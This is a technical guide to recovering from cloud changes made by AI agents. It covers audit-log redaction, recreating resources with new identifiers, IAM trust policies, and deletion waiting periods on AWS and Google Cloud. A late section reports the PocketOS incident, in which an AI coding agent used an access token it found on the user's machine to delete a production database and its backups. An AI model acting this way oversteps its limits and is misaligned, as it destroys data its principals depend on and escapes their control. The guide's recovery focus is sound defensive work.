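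GKE logs only metadata, such as the caller and time, for calls involving Secrets and ConfigMaps. Secrets hold passwords and keys, while ConfigMaps are meant for ordinary settings. Aqua Security's *3.2 Logging* recommends this limit for both, to avoid logging sensitive data. The precaution is reasonable because people do put passwords in ConfigMaps, but it also prevents operators from using the log to restore harmless ConfigMap settings.

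### Harmless and fatal omissions

An omitted value prevents a reversal only if the inverse call needs it and the operator can't get it anywhere else. The same log entry can therefore be enough for one reversal but not for another. If an agent creates a Lambda function, the operator can delete it using only the name in the CreateFunction entry. If the agent deletes a function that an engineer created, the operator needs the engineer's CreateFunction entry to rebuild it, but that entry omits the code, so the operator also needs a copy of the code from elsewhere.

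| Missing value | What the operator wants to do | Effect on the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Private key in a CreateKeyPair entry | Delete the agent's key pair | Harmless |
| User data in a RunInstances entry | Terminate the agent's machine | Harmless |
| User data in a RunInstances entry | Rebuild a machine the agent terminated | Fatal if the machine needs it |
| Code in a CreateFunction entry | Delete the agent's function | Harmless |
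| Code in a CreateFunction entry | Rebuild a function the agent deleted | Fatal unless the code is in S3 |
| Old environment variables | Restore variables the agent replaced | Fatal unless a published version has them |
| Old contents of a ConfigMap | Restore settings the agent replaced | Fatal |
| Identifiers in an oversized RunInstances response | Terminate the agent's machines | Harmless if the operator can find the machines |

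Most of the harmless cases involve undoing creations. Creations were already the easiest calls to reverse, so redaction mainly makes the difficult cases harder.

### Telling an omitted value from one never sent

When a parameter is missing from an entry, the operator needs to know whether the caller sent it. These checks settle many cases:

1. If there is a marker, the caller sent a value and the provider removed it.
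2. If the API requires the parameter and the call succeeded, the caller must have sent it.
3. If the provider's documentation lists the parameter as omitted, its absence shows nothing either way.
4. Otherwise, the caller probably didn't send it. This is weaker evidence on Google Cloud, where services can omit parameters without listing them.

A null requestParameters field doesn't prove that the request was empty. AWS's Lambda guide has a sample log entry for a denied GetFunction call. Its requestParameters field is null, but the error message contains the name of the function the caller asked for.

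The limits on a particular call can help the operator rule out unlogged changes. ModifyInstanceAttribute requires only the machine's identifier, so the second check doesn't cover its other parameters. But each call can change only one attribute, so if the entry shows a new machine type, the operator knows that the call didn't also replace the user data.

UpdateFunctionConfiguration has no such rule. Suppose an agent's log entry for this call contains a new time limit for a function. The entry would look the same whether the agent changed only the time limit or also replaced the environment variables. The live function has the current variables but doesn't show when they were set. Unless a published version has the earlier variables, the operator can't tell whether there is anything to restore.

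AWS may later issue a correction that supplies a missing value, and the updatedFields list in the correction's addendum shows which parts of the entry changed. But a correction probably won't include a secret that AWS removed on purpose.

### Finding or replacing the missing value

The easiest source is a resource that still exists. For example, an operator can read a virtual machine's user data with DescribeInstanceAttribute:

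```
aws ec2 describe-instance-attribute --attribute userData \
    --instance-id i-1234567890abcdef0
```

The command returns the current user data encoded in base64, so the operator has to decode it. It can't recover an earlier version that the agent overwrote. After a termination, it can still help if another machine was launched with the same script. Operators should also save the user data of any machine the agent created before terminating it, in case investigators need it. The command may trigger a security alert, since Elastic's *AWS EC2 User Data Retrieval for EC2 Instance* describes a rule that detects this kind of request.

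If the missing value is a password or key, it may be in a separate secret store. Google's is Secret Manager, where each secret has numbered versions. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.secretmanager.v1* says that the AccessSecretVersion method returns the secret itself. Callers can ask for "latest", but that means the most recently created version. If the agent added version 8, the operator has to ask for version 7 by number:

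```
gcloud secrets versions access 7 --secret=db-password
```

Some secrets aren't stored anywhere the operator can reach. For example, AWS doesn't keep the private key of a key pair it creates, so if the only copy is lost, the operator has to create a new key pair and update whatever relied on the old one. A new password or key can get a service working again, but it can't decrypt files encrypted with the old one.

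## Recreated resources with new identifiers, addresses and keys

Creating a deleted resource again doesn't reverse the deletion. If an agent terminates a virtual machine, an operator who finds all of its settings, including the script in its user data, can launch another machine with them. But AWS will give the new machine a different identifier and usually a different public address, and alarms, scripts and other companies' firewalls will still contain the old ones.

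Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, had this problem when they built an undo tool for AWS. They call an operation "partly reversible" if later calls can restore only some of a resource's properties. Calls can't restore properties such as identifiers, automatically assigned addresses and creation times. They let the operator list the properties that matter, then removed the rest from the planning model and checked whether the operations were undoable in the smaller model. An operator who resizes a group of web servers, for example, probably doesn't care about creation times.

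With such a model, they found that their own routine tasks, such as enlarging a disk or upgrading an application, could be undone. But the model also replaced each deletion with a "pseudo-delete", which left the resource in place until the operator committed the change, so the result doesn't apply when an agent has already deleted a resource. To undo a real deletion, the operator has to know which of the lost properties other programs and resources refer to.

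### Identifiers that AWS never reuses

Wada and Weber (2016), in *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, give the example of relaunching a terminated machine from the same disk image, where the user can't get back the old identifier or public DNS name if other users have taken them. On AWS, the old identifier is unavailable even if no one else has taken it. In an accepted answer on re:Post, its support forum, AWS says that instance identifiers are unique across all accounts and Regions and that it never reuses them.

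Because of this rule, a script that still contains a terminated machine's identifier will fail with an error instead of stopping or deleting somebody else's machine. Names and addresses don't offer this protection, because another customer can sometimes take them.

A recreated security group also gets a new identifier, which matters because firewall rules often refer to other groups. For example, a database's security group might admit traffic from any machine in the "web" group. According to AWS's *DeleteSecurityGroup*, AWS refuses to delete a group while a machine or network interface uses it, or while another group in the same network refers to it. An agent that deleted the web group may therefore have had to revoke the database rule first. The operator can check the log entries just before the deletion for references that need to be restored with the new group's identifier.

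That check doesn't catch every reference from other networks. A rule in a connected network can still refer to a deleted group. AWS calls such rules "stale" and leaves customers to remove them. The command-line tool can list stale rules, and AWS's example includes a login rule that refers to a group in a neighbouring network. The list is useful after a deletion because each stale rule should probably now refer to the new group.

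Replacing one resource can force an operator to replace others. Most AWS resources can switch security groups at any time, but Cloud Posse's *The Difficulty of Managing AWS Security Groups with Terraform* warns that a few can't, and that Terraform deletes and recreates those. Each then gets a new identifier too, and anything that referred to the old one needs updating.

### An IAM role recreated under the same name

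People refer to IAM roles by name, so creating a role again under its old name might seem to restore it. But each role also has a unique ID that begins with AROA, and AWS generates a new one every time. CloudNation, a consultancy, deleted and recreated a role with identical properties and printed both IDs:

```
Before   AROATCKAOIHV7CDAXPK5U
After    AROATCKAOIHV3OY4IAMTV
```

The change breaks trust policies for the same reason that the recreated user maria had no access to the bucket. Suppose the role "deployer" has a trust policy that lets the role "builder" use it, and the policy refers to builder by its full identifier, or Amazon Resource Name (ARN). According to AWS's IAM guide, IAM replaces the ARN with builder's unique ID when somebody saves the policy, and translates it back whenever somebody views the policy. Once an agent deletes builder, the translation fails and the policy shows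 the ID, which a recreated builder won't match.

AWS designed IAM this way to stop people from gaining access by deleting a trusted role and creating their own under the same name. The design also stops a role from regaining its access when an operator recreates it to repair an agent's mistake.

To fix the policy, the operator replaces the old ID with the ARN and saves the policy, and IAM then stores the new role's ID. The audit log entry for the call that set the trust policy contains the document as the caller sent it, with the ARN, so the operator can resend that document once the new role exists. A copy of the live policy made after the deletion would contain only the old ID. According to AWS re:Post, an ID in a trust policy that begins with AROA for roles or AIDA for users indicates that somebody deleted the role or user. Searching policies for those prefixes is a quick way to find broken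 references.

A policy doesn't break if it identifies the role in an aws:PrincipalArn condition, because IAM compares that ARN as text and doesn't convert it to an ID. A new role with the same name then gets the old role's access. This is convenient after an accident, but it leaves the policy without the protection that the conversion provides.

Statements that deny access deserve the most attention. If a statement that allows access stops matching, a program fails and somebody usually notices. But suppose a bucket policy allows everyone in the company to read a bucket's files and denies access to builder. After builder is recreated, the denial would still refer to the old ID, so the new builder could read the files without anyone seeing an error.

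Operators can't always choose the role's name either. IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for employee sign-in, creates roles whose names end in a unique suffix, such as AWSReservedSSO_DatabaseAdministrator_1234567890abcdef. If an agent removes the last assignment of a set of permissions in an account, Identity Center deletes the role and creates a new one when the set is next assigned there, according to AWS. The new role's ARN will presumably differ, so even a policy that compares ARNs as text would need an update, unless it has a wildcard in place of the suffix.

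### A Google service account recreated under the same email

Google's service accounts have the same problem but a better remedy. Each has an email address that the customer partly chooses and a 21-digit numeric ID that Google assigns. Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts* says that a new account with the old email is a separate identity and doesn't inherit the old account's roles. Undeleting the original account preserves its identity and is usually possible within 30 days of deletion.

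| | Creating the account again | Undeleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Same | Same |
| Numeric ID | New | Same |
| Roles | None until somebody grants them | Same |

Undeleting requires the numeric ID, and the audit log has it. The ID comes at the end of the resourceName field in the entry for the DeleteServiceAccount call. The operator then runs:

```
gcloud beta iam service-accounts undelete 123456789012345678901
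```

Google can't undelete a service account while another has the same name. An operator who responds to a failing program by recreating its missing account will therefore have to delete the replacement before restoring the original. Anything granted to the replacement won't carry over.

If it's too late to undelete the account, the operator has to create a new one, revoke the old account's roles and grant them to the new one. The deleted account's role bindings remain visible for a while and look like this:

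```
deleted:serviceAccount:my-service-account@project-id
    .iam.gserviceaccount.com?uid=123456789012345678901
```

Google removes these within 60 days of the deletion. Until then, the operator can use them to see which roles to grant again, but has to check every project where the account might have had access. Once they are gone, the operator can look for the original grants in the audit log's policy deltas.

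### IP addresses

A virtual machine on AWS can have a private address, for traffic within its network, and a public one, for traffic from the internet. The private address is easy to restore if the replacement machine is in the same subnet and nothing else has taken the address. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, AWS releases the address when somebody terminates the original machine, but the caller can request it when launching the replacement.

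Public addresses come from a pool that all AWS customers share. When somebody stops or terminates a machine, its automatically assigned address goes back to the pool, and the customer can't reuse it. The StopInstances log entry contains everything needed to start the machine again, but the machine will have a different public address, even if the operator knows the old one. According to AWS re:Post, customers also can't convert an automatically assigned address into a permanent one.

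The permanent kind is an Elastic IP address, which belongs to the customer's account until somebody releases it. AWS introduced a way to get released addresses back in 2017. According to AWS's *Release an Elastic IP address*, the operator asks for the old address by number:

```
aws ec2 allocate-address --domain vpc --address 203.0.113.3
```

Recovery fails if AWS has given the address to another account or if recovering it would put the customer over their limit on Elastic IP addresses. AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) now allows customers to recover accidentally released* (2017) says that recovery is more likely to work the sooner the customer tries. AWS doesn't say how long it holds a released address, so an operator should try to recover it before making repairs that can wait. The recovered address won't have its old tags, and the operator still has to attach it to a machine.

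A request to release an address usually contains an allocation ID, such as eipalloc-64d5890a, rather than the address itself. The operator can look for the log entry for the original allocation, since its response includes both. If that entry is no longer in the log, the address may still appear in references that the deletion broke, such as a DNS record or a partner's firewall rule.

### Database endpoints, name servers and bucket names

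Programs usually connect to a managed database through its endpoint, a host name they look up in DNS. For RDS, the endpoint includes the name the customer gave the database, according to an answer on AWS re:Post. So a database restored from a backup under the old name can have the old endpoint. AWS's *Endpoint Renaming for Amazon RDS* explains that if the operator has already restored the database under a different name, renaming it lets applications connect without any changes. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, works similarly, according to another post on AWS re:Post.

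If an operator creates an empty database under the old name, programs will connect to it and may begin writing new records. It's safer to restore the data under a temporary name, check it, and then rename the database. The restored database also has a new internal resource ID. Policies that let people sign in through IAM refer to that ID, so they need updating even though the endpoint is the same.

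DNS is harder to repair. Route 53, AWS's DNS service, keeps a domain's records in a hosted zone. It assigns each new zone a unique set of four name servers by default, and the domain's registrar directs the rest of the internet to them. AWS's *Deleting a public hosted zone* says that customers can't undelete a zone. They have to create another and give its name servers to the registrar, and the change can take up to 48 hours to take effect. AWS also warns that somebody could hijack the domain in the meantime.

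By contrast, the zone's records are unusually easy to recover from the log. AWS won't delete a zone until the caller has deleted all its records except two default kinds. Route 53 requires each deletion request to include the record's full contents, so an agent that empties and deletes a zone leaves a copy of almost everything it removed. The operator can change each logged "DELETE" to "CREATE" and send the records to the new zone. Only the name servers are missing, and knowing the old ones doesn't help because, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, a customer who has deleted a zone can't create another with the same four.

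Customers can avoid this if they prepared for it. AWS's *CreateReusableDelegationSet* describes a call that saves a set of four name servers for use with several zones. The call can take them from an existing zone, but only before the zone is deleted. If the deleted zone used such a set, the operator can create a new zone with the same name servers, so they don't have to contact the registrar.

After an agent deletes a storage bucket, the operator can create another with the same name, but so can anyone else. Most S3 buckets use a shared namespace in which each name is unique across all AWS customers, and Google's bucket names are unique across Google Cloud. If a stranger takes the name first, the operator has to choose a new one, and programs that still have the old name in their settings might upload files to the stranger's bucket or read files that the stranger put there. If a request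 includes the expected owner's account number, S3 rejects it when somebody else owns the bucket, but many programs don't include the number. If the bucket's name matters, recreating the bucket should be one of the first steps, even before looking for the files.

### Keys

An IAM access key is a credential that programs use to call AWS. It has an identifier, which appears in audit entries, and a secret, which AWS returns only once, in its response to the call that creates the key. CloudTrail leaves the secret out of the log. If an agent deletes an access key, the operator can create another for the same user, but both its identifier and its secret will be new. Finding a saved copy of the old secret doesn't help because AWS no longer accepts it. (If the agent only deactivated the key, the operator can reactivate it and nothing else has to change.)

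When Google generates a service account key, it gives the private half to the caller once and keeps only the public half. If an agent deletes the key, the operator has to issue a new one and deliver it to each program that used the old one.

The audit log can help find those programs. CloudTrail entries include the identifier of the access key that signed the call, along with the caller's IP address and software. The operator can search for the deleted key:

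```
aws cloudtrail lookup-events --region us-east-1 \
    --lookup-attributes \
    AttributeKey=AccessKeyId,AttributeValue=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
```

The search covers one Region at a time. It also has the event history's usual gaps, so it misses programs that only read and write files in S3. It could easily miss a program that runs once a year too, and that program could fail months later.

Key pairs for logging in to EC2 machines are easier to restore than IAM access keys, because EC2 accepts a key that the customer supplies, while IAM generates every access key itself. If an engineer still has the private key, the operator can compute the public key from it and register that with the ImportKeyPair call. The key pair will have a new identifier, but the engineer can keep using the same private key file.

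Encryption keys are the worst case because a replacement key has new secret material and so can't decrypt data encrypted with the old key. The operator should first check whether the deletion has taken effect, since AWS imposes a waiting period during which the customer can cancel it.

Replacing the key can hide the damage. Programs often refer to an encryption key by an alias, a name the customer can move from one key to another. If an operator creates a new key and moves the alias to it, programs can encrypt new files and may appear to have recovered, but they will fail when they try to read an old file. Customers who supplied the secret material themselves can't make the old data readable by importing the same material into an ordinary new key, because AWS ties encrypted data to the particular key resource.

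### Replacing old values with new ones

Once the operator has taken back whatever is recoverable, the remaining references need new values. The basic tool is a map from each old value to its replacement. An invented example might look like this:

| Resource | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Security group | sg-0a11c2d3 | sg-0f94e5b6 |
| Virtual machine | i-07aa31bc | i-0c52d9ef |
| Machine's public address | 198.51.100.20 | 203.0.113.77 |
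| Role, in trust policies | AROAEXAMPLEOLDID | arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/builder |

The last row maps an ID to an ARN because the operator writes the ARN and IAM converts it to an ID. The old values come from the log or from broken references, and the new ones come from the responses to the operator's calls. For keys, the map should record where the new secret is stored, but not the secret itself, since several people may need to read the map.

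The operator has to use the map while rebuilding, as well as afterwards. Suppose the agent deleted both the security group and the machine in this example. The old log entry for launching the machine refers to sg-0a11c2d3, so resending that request would fail. The procedure is:

```
map = empty
for each deleted resource, starting with those others need:
    settings = the resource's old settings
    replace any old values in settings, using map
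    create the resource from settings
    add each value that changed to map
for each old value in map:
    find every reference to it
    for each reference, in a safe order:
        replace the old value and test the result
```

Finding the references is the slow part. The operator can start in the live account by listing stale firewall rules and searching policies for IDs that begin with AROA or AIDA on AWS, or for members that begin with "deleted:" on Google Cloud. The operator can then search old audit entries for the old identifiers. For example, a request that created an alarm for i-07aa31bc will contain that identifier. Addresses and bucket names are often also in Lambda functions' environment variables and machines' user data, which the operator has to search in the live account.

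The search should match whole values, because replacing 10.0.1.2 everywhere would also alter 10.0.1.25. If the operator recreates a resource twice, the map should point to the latest version. Some references, such as those in incident reports and the labels of old backups, should keep the old identifier because it is still correct there.

AWS's instructions for moving DNS zones to reusable name servers suggest an order for recreating a zone. The customer recreates the zone with caching times of 60 seconds or less, recreates the records, changes the name servers at the registrar, watches the traffic, and only then restores the original caching times. With short caching times, a mistake in the new records lasts about a minute in most places instead of hours.

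### References outside the account

Some references are in systems that the operator doesn't control. In its *ReleaseAddress* documentation, AWS tells customers who release an address to update any servers or devices that communicate with it. These can include a partner's firewall that accepts traffic only from certain addresses. The partner added the address to its own equipment without calling AWS, so CloudTrail has no record of the change. The operator might learn about the partner from a contract, an old email or a complaint.

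The operator also can't clear the DNS caches of resolvers, the servers that look up domain names for internet users, and mostly has to wait for the cached records to expire. Resolvers typically cache a domain's name servers for 24 to 48 hours, according to AWS's *My domain is unavailable on the internet*. A similar delay affects a machine with a new public address. AWS warns that the change can take up to 24 hours to spread. During that time, requests may still go to the old address, which may already belong to another customer.

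Client programs can hold old values for much longer. A phone app with a bucket's name or a database's address written into its code will keep using it until each user installs an update. This is a strong reason to try to recover a public name or address before replacing it.

Many software vendors have a role in their own AWS account, and their customers write trust policies that let this role into the customers' accounts. Frichette warns in *Why Recreating an IAM Role Doesn't Restore Trust* that deleting and recreating such a role can also disrupt access across accounts and integrations with other companies. The vendor can't repair this alone, because each customer has to save their own trust policy again.

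When a role in one account assumes a role in another, CloudTrail records the AssumeRole call in both accounts, so a vendor can search its log for the deleted role's AssumeRole calls and list the customers to contact. The list will omit any customer whose account the role didn't enter during the period the log covers.

The following table sorts the main values by whether an operator can get them back.

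| Value | Can the operator get it back? | Condition or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an IAM role or user | Yes, by choosing it | Nothing else has the name, but the unique ID is new |
| Private address of an EC2 machine | Yes, by choosing it | The address is free and the machine is in the same subnet |
| RDS endpoint | Yes, by choosing the database's name | Nothing else in the account and Region has the name |
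| Elastic IP address | Sometimes | AWS hasn't given it to another account, and the customer is within their limit |
| Numeric ID of a Google service account | Sometimes | The operator can still undelete the account |
| Name of a storage bucket | Sometimes | Nobody else has taken it |
| Name servers of a Route 53 zone | Sometimes | The old zone used a reusable set |
| EC2 login key | Sometimes | Somebody still has the private key |
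| Identifier of an EC2 machine or security group | Never | References need the new identifier |
| Unique ID of an IAM role or user | Never | Somebody has to save each affected policy again |
| Automatically assigned public address | Never | References need the new address |
| Deleted IAM access key or Google-generated service account key | Never | Each program needs a new key |
| Encryption key, once AWS has deleted it | Never | Data that only this key can decrypt is lost |

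## Operations with no inverse and deletions with a deadline

After some calls, an operator has no way to restore what was there, even if they know every old setting and accept every new identifier. The audit entry still usually shows what the agent affected and when, which helps the operator work out whom to tell.

### Lost content and lost keys

The simplest case is a deleted disk, database or file that nobody copied. If the log covers that kind of call, the entry gives the resource's identifier and the deletion time. The operator can then look for the last backup before that time and tell the people who use the data which period is missing.

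RDS logs more about a deletion than most services. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the response describes the deleted database, and the sample response includes its engine version, storage size, machine class, endpoint and administrator's user name. These details should also be in the log. They are enough to build a database much like the old one, but it would be empty because the log has none of the rows.

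The rows may survive in a read replica, an up-to-date copy that RDS maintains for programs to read instead of the original. When somebody deletes the original, RDS turns each replica in the same Region into a standalone database, as AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains. An operator should look for a replica before reporting the data lost.

Destroying an encryption key leaves the files in place but makes them unreadable. AWS says its key management service (KMS) doesn't track what customers encrypt with each key, so the operator has to infer the extent of the loss from logged requests to use the key. Recent decryptions may appear in the 90-day event history, but an archive that nobody has opened for two years won't.

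Deleting an asymmetric key may also affect people outside the company. The key has a public half, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private half, which stays in KMS and decrypts it. After the key is deleted, people who have the public half can still encrypt messages, but nobody can decrypt them, and AWS doesn't notify the senders. AWS suggests checking CloudTrail for downloads of the public key. If there were any, the operator has to find out who received it.

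Some deletions involving KMS keys can be undone. If an agent deletes only the secret material that a customer imported into a key, the operator can restore the key by importing the same material again. If the agent deletes a regional replica of a key, the operator can recreate it from the primary.

### Leaked data, spent money and locked files

An API call that leaks data usually has an opposite call, but making that call may not undo the leak. Suppose an agent shares a snapshot, a saved copy of a virtual machine's disk, with another AWS account. A detection rule in Elastic's *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public* reads the snapshot's identifier and the receiving account from the logged request, and the operator can use both to withdraw access. But withdrawing access doesn't affect any copy the recipient has already made. AWS's *Use Amazon EBS snapshots that are shared with you* explains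 how recipients can copy a shared snapshot into their own account and encrypt the copy with their own key.

In the planning model, withdrawing access restores every fact about the operator's account, but the model does not represent what the recipient now knows.

The log also may not show whether anyone read the exposed data. Management events can show when somebody copied a snapshot, according to AWS (2021). But another account can also read a shared snapshot block by block, and AWS doesn't send the log entries for those reads to the snapshot's owner. CloudTrail doesn't log file reads by default either, so reads from a public bucket can also go unrecorded. In both cases the operator knows when the exposure began and ended, and should assume that somebody read everything during that time. The operator should therefore change any exposed passwords and tell the people whose data was exposed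 and, in some countries, a regulator. An email that the agent sent can't be taken back either, but the operator can write to the same recipients again.

If an agent starts a hundred machines on Friday and the operator terminates them on Monday, the company still owes for the weekend. The log entries give the machine types and the times, which is enough to estimate the cost for whoever pays the bill. Some charges continue after the resource is gone. For example, AWS bills a company for reserved database capacity under the contract even after somebody deletes the database.

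A deleted Google Cloud project still counts towards the customer's project quota for 30 days after deletion, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*. An agent that creates projects until it reaches the quota can therefore prevent other users from creating any for a month, even if an operator deletes the agent's projects immediately.

Locking data causes the opposite problem from deleting it, because the operator can't get rid of it. S3's Object Lock prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a version of a file until a set date. In compliance mode, nobody can shorten that period, not even the account's root user, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. The only way to delete the file sooner is to delete the whole AWS account. If an agent mistakenly locks a terabyte of temporary files until 2036, the company will pay to store them until then.

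Object Lock also has a governance mode, in which a user with a special permission can remove the lock, so the operator needs to know which mode the agent chose. The default log probably won't include a request to lock a single file, because that is an object-level call, but the operator can read the lock's mode and date from the live file.

An agent can also make a bucket-level call that locks new files by default. Reversing that call stops S3 from locking later files, but files that arrived in the meantime keep their locks. The operator can still hide a locked file with an ordinary deletion. Whoever handles requests to erase personal data also needs to know about the locks, because the company can't erase anything in those files until the locks expire.

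### Deletions that take effect later

Providers prevent some of these losses by delaying deletion. During the delay, a restore call brings the resource back with its identity intact, so the deletion has an inverse until the delay ends. The delays for the main resources are as follows.

| Resource | Restore call | Period | Must somebody enable it beforehand? | Can the caller shorten or skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
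| AWS KMS key | CancelKeyDeletion | 30 days by default, 7 at least | No | Shorten to 7 days, but not skip |
| AWS Secrets Manager secret | RestoreSecret | 30 days by default, 7 at least | No | Shorten to 7 days, or skip |
| AWS disk | Restore from Recycle Bin | 1 to 7 days | Yes, with a retention rule | Not in the deletion request |
| AWS snapshot or machine image | Restore from Recycle Bin | 1 to 365 days | Yes, with a retention rule | Not in the deletion request |
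| Google Cloud project | projects.undelete | 30 days, but less for some contents | No | No |
| Google Cloud service account | serviceAccounts.undelete | 30 days | No | No |
| Google Cloud KMS key version | RestoreCryptoKeyVersion | 30 days by default, usually 1 to 120 | No | Only when creating the key |
| Cloud Storage file or bucket | Restore from soft delete | 7 days by default, up to 90 | No, on by default | Not in the deletion request, but can disable it first |

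After an incident, the operator should list the agent's deletions by deadline and start with the earliest. Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and similar secrets, returns the date in its response to the deletion. For a KMS key, the operator can look up the date with DescribeKey. The restore calls themselves need little more than an identifier:

```
aws secretsmanager restore-secret --secret-id MyTestDatabaseSecret
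aws kms cancel-key-deletion --key-id 1234abcd-12ab-34cd-56ef-1234567890ab
```

According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, nobody can use a KMS key while it is waiting for deletion, so programs that need the key will start to fail while the deletion can still be cancelled. But many AWS services use the KMS key only to decrypt a second key, which then encrypts the data. A service that has already decrypted its second key can carry on until it next needs the KMS key. A machine that restarts once a quarter could therefore run normally throughout the 30 days and fail afterwards, so the absence of errors doesn't prove that nothing needs the key.

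Recycle Bin is the weakest protection in the table because it does nothing by default. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that customers must first create a retention rule, which applies either to resources with certain tags or to everything of one type in a Region. Without a matching rule, deletion is permanent, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. With a matching rule, the bin also keeps disks that AWS deletes when someone terminates their virtual machine. The operator still can't recover the terminated machine, but can attach its disks to a replacement.

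An agent can't empty the bin by hand, but it might change or delete the rule before it deletes the disk. AWS added a lock to prevent this for Region-level rules (*Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes*, 2022). An alarm that waits for AWS's deleteVolume event will go off too late, because AWS sends that event only once the disk has left the bin for good.

Google Cloud fixes the waiting period for destroying an encryption key when the key is created. An agent therefore can't shorten the wait for a key that an engineer created, but it could have chosen a short wait for a key it created itself. Google Cloud's *Key version states* gives the minimum as 24 hours, or zero for import-only keys. *Destroy and restore key versions* says that an organisation can enforce a longer minimum. It gives the default as 30 days, but comments in its Go sample code still say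 24 hours. An operator who relied on those comments might stop trying to restore a key that could be recovered for another four weeks.

### What a restore call leaves undone

Restore calls preserve a resource's identity, but they don't always restore its exact prior state. A Google Cloud key version comes back disabled, so programs can't use it until the operator enables it. A snapshot restored from the Recycle Bin keeps its old sharing permissions, so if the agent shared it with another account before deleting it, restoring it gives that account access again.

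Google Cloud projects need the most work to restore. A restored project has no billing account until somebody links one, and its services can take up to 36 hours to recover fully. A deleted project can be restored for 30 days, but some of its contents may be lost sooner. Files in Cloud Storage may be gone after seven days, and Google Cloud has warned that buckets without soft delete may be lost immediately. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, soft delete doesn't help while the project itself is deleted, so the operator should restore the project within the first week.

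Google emails the user who shut the project down and any technical contacts the company has registered. If an agent shut it down through its own service account and the company registered no contacts, the warning may reach nobody.

A deleted Cloud Storage bucket can't be restored while a new bucket has its name, so the operator should try to restore it before creating a replacement to protect the name. Restoring through the API brings back an empty bucket, and the operator has to restore the files in a second step.

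### How request parameters decide the matter

A program can't always tell from a method's name whether a deletion is reversible. DeleteSecret normally allows 30 days to restore the secret. If the parameter ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery is true, there is no recovery period, and AWS's *DeleteSecret* warns that the secret is lost permanently. AWS (2018) introduced the parameter to help automation jobs that delete and recreate secrets. An AI agent rebuilding an environment could easily have the same reason to use it.

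The choice is less drastic for KMS keys, because the caller can set the waiting period before deletion but can't make it shorter than seven days. In an S3 bucket with versioning, a delete request only hides the file unless it includes a version ID, in which case it permanently deletes that version.

By default, RDS takes a final snapshot before deleting a database (SkipFinalSnapshot is false) and deletes the automated backups in the same Region (DeleteAutomatedBackups is true). Logged requests often omit parameters that the caller left at their defaults, so the operator has to read a missing SkipFinalSnapshot as false and a missing DeleteAutomatedBackups as true.

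| SkipFinalSnapshot | DeleteAutomatedBackups | What the deletion leaves to restore from |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false | Missing or true | A final snapshot |
| Missing or false | False | A final snapshot and the automated backups |
| True | False | The automated backups, until their retention period ends |
| True | Missing or true | Neither |

Even in the last row, RDS keeps manual snapshots and any backups already copied to another Region. When RDS makes a final snapshot, the caller must name it, so the log entry should contain the name the operator needs to restore it. AWS's sample request for DeleteDBInstance belongs in the last row because it sets SkipFinalSnapshot to true and doesn't mention automated backups. An agent that copied the sample would delete the database and its automated backups without making a final snapshot.

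If nothing is left to restore from, the operator should contact AWS Support at once. AWS says recovery "might be possible for up to six days" after the deletion request, but it offers no API call for this.

Whether a deletion can be undone sometimes depends on a setting outside the deletion request. Cloud Storage, for example, applies the soft delete policy in force at the time of the deletion. If an agent deletes a file and then disables soft delete, the operator can still restore the file for the original seven days, but if the agent disables soft delete first, the deletion is permanent. The default log may omit both the file's deletion and the details of the new policy. Listing the bucket's soft-deleted files is quicker than working out from the log whether the file can be restored.

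### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the date as 24 April. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database and "all volume-level backups" with one call. The AI Incident Database quotes him as writing that the deletion took nine seconds.

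The database was hosted on Railway, whose account of what happened is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to call volumeDelete, which deletes a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. The request's only parameter was the volume's identifier.

Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The API deleted volumes immediately and offered no undo. An operator who knew only the dashboard would have expected the same 48 hours, and nothing in the API request would have indicated otherwise.

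Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He says Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even if a customer sets up none, and that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say outright which copy Railway used. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*, a news aggregator's summary, attributes the recovery to the off-site backups, which seems likely.

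Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Press accounts can still give the impression that some of the data was lost for good. Mallett, for example, quotes Crane as writing that three months of reservations were "gone", but Crane presumably wrote this before the recovery.

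The log would have been little use here, because even a perfect record of the call would have contained only an identifier, a time and a caller, and Railway's API had no call to reverse the deletion. PocketOS depended on a copy it didn't control and on another company's staff being willing to retrieve it.

Railway has since changed its API to delay all deletions by 48 hours, so the same request that was irreversible in April can now be undone within that time.

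### Compensation when nothing can be restored

PocketOS staff rebuilt customer records from payment receipts and email logs before Railway recovered the data, according to Particle News. This is compensation, which makes up for an effect without restoring the exact earlier state. A receipt can show that a customer paid for a car, but it may not include a later change to the pick-up time. Rebuilt records can be good enough to keep a business running and still contain errors, so staff should mark them as rebuilt and compare them with the originals if those are recovered.

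When an operation can't be undone, the operator can still ask a provider for a refund, send a correction to people who received a mistaken message, or ask a partner to resend its files after a key's deletion. Most of this work happens outside the cloud account, and the operator can't derive it from an audit entry as they can derive the inverse of a logged AttachPolicy request. The entry mainly helps the operator determine the scope of the loss, such as the hours during which a bucket was public.

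*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes. It argues that an agent's external commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, should remain traceable to whatever authorised them.

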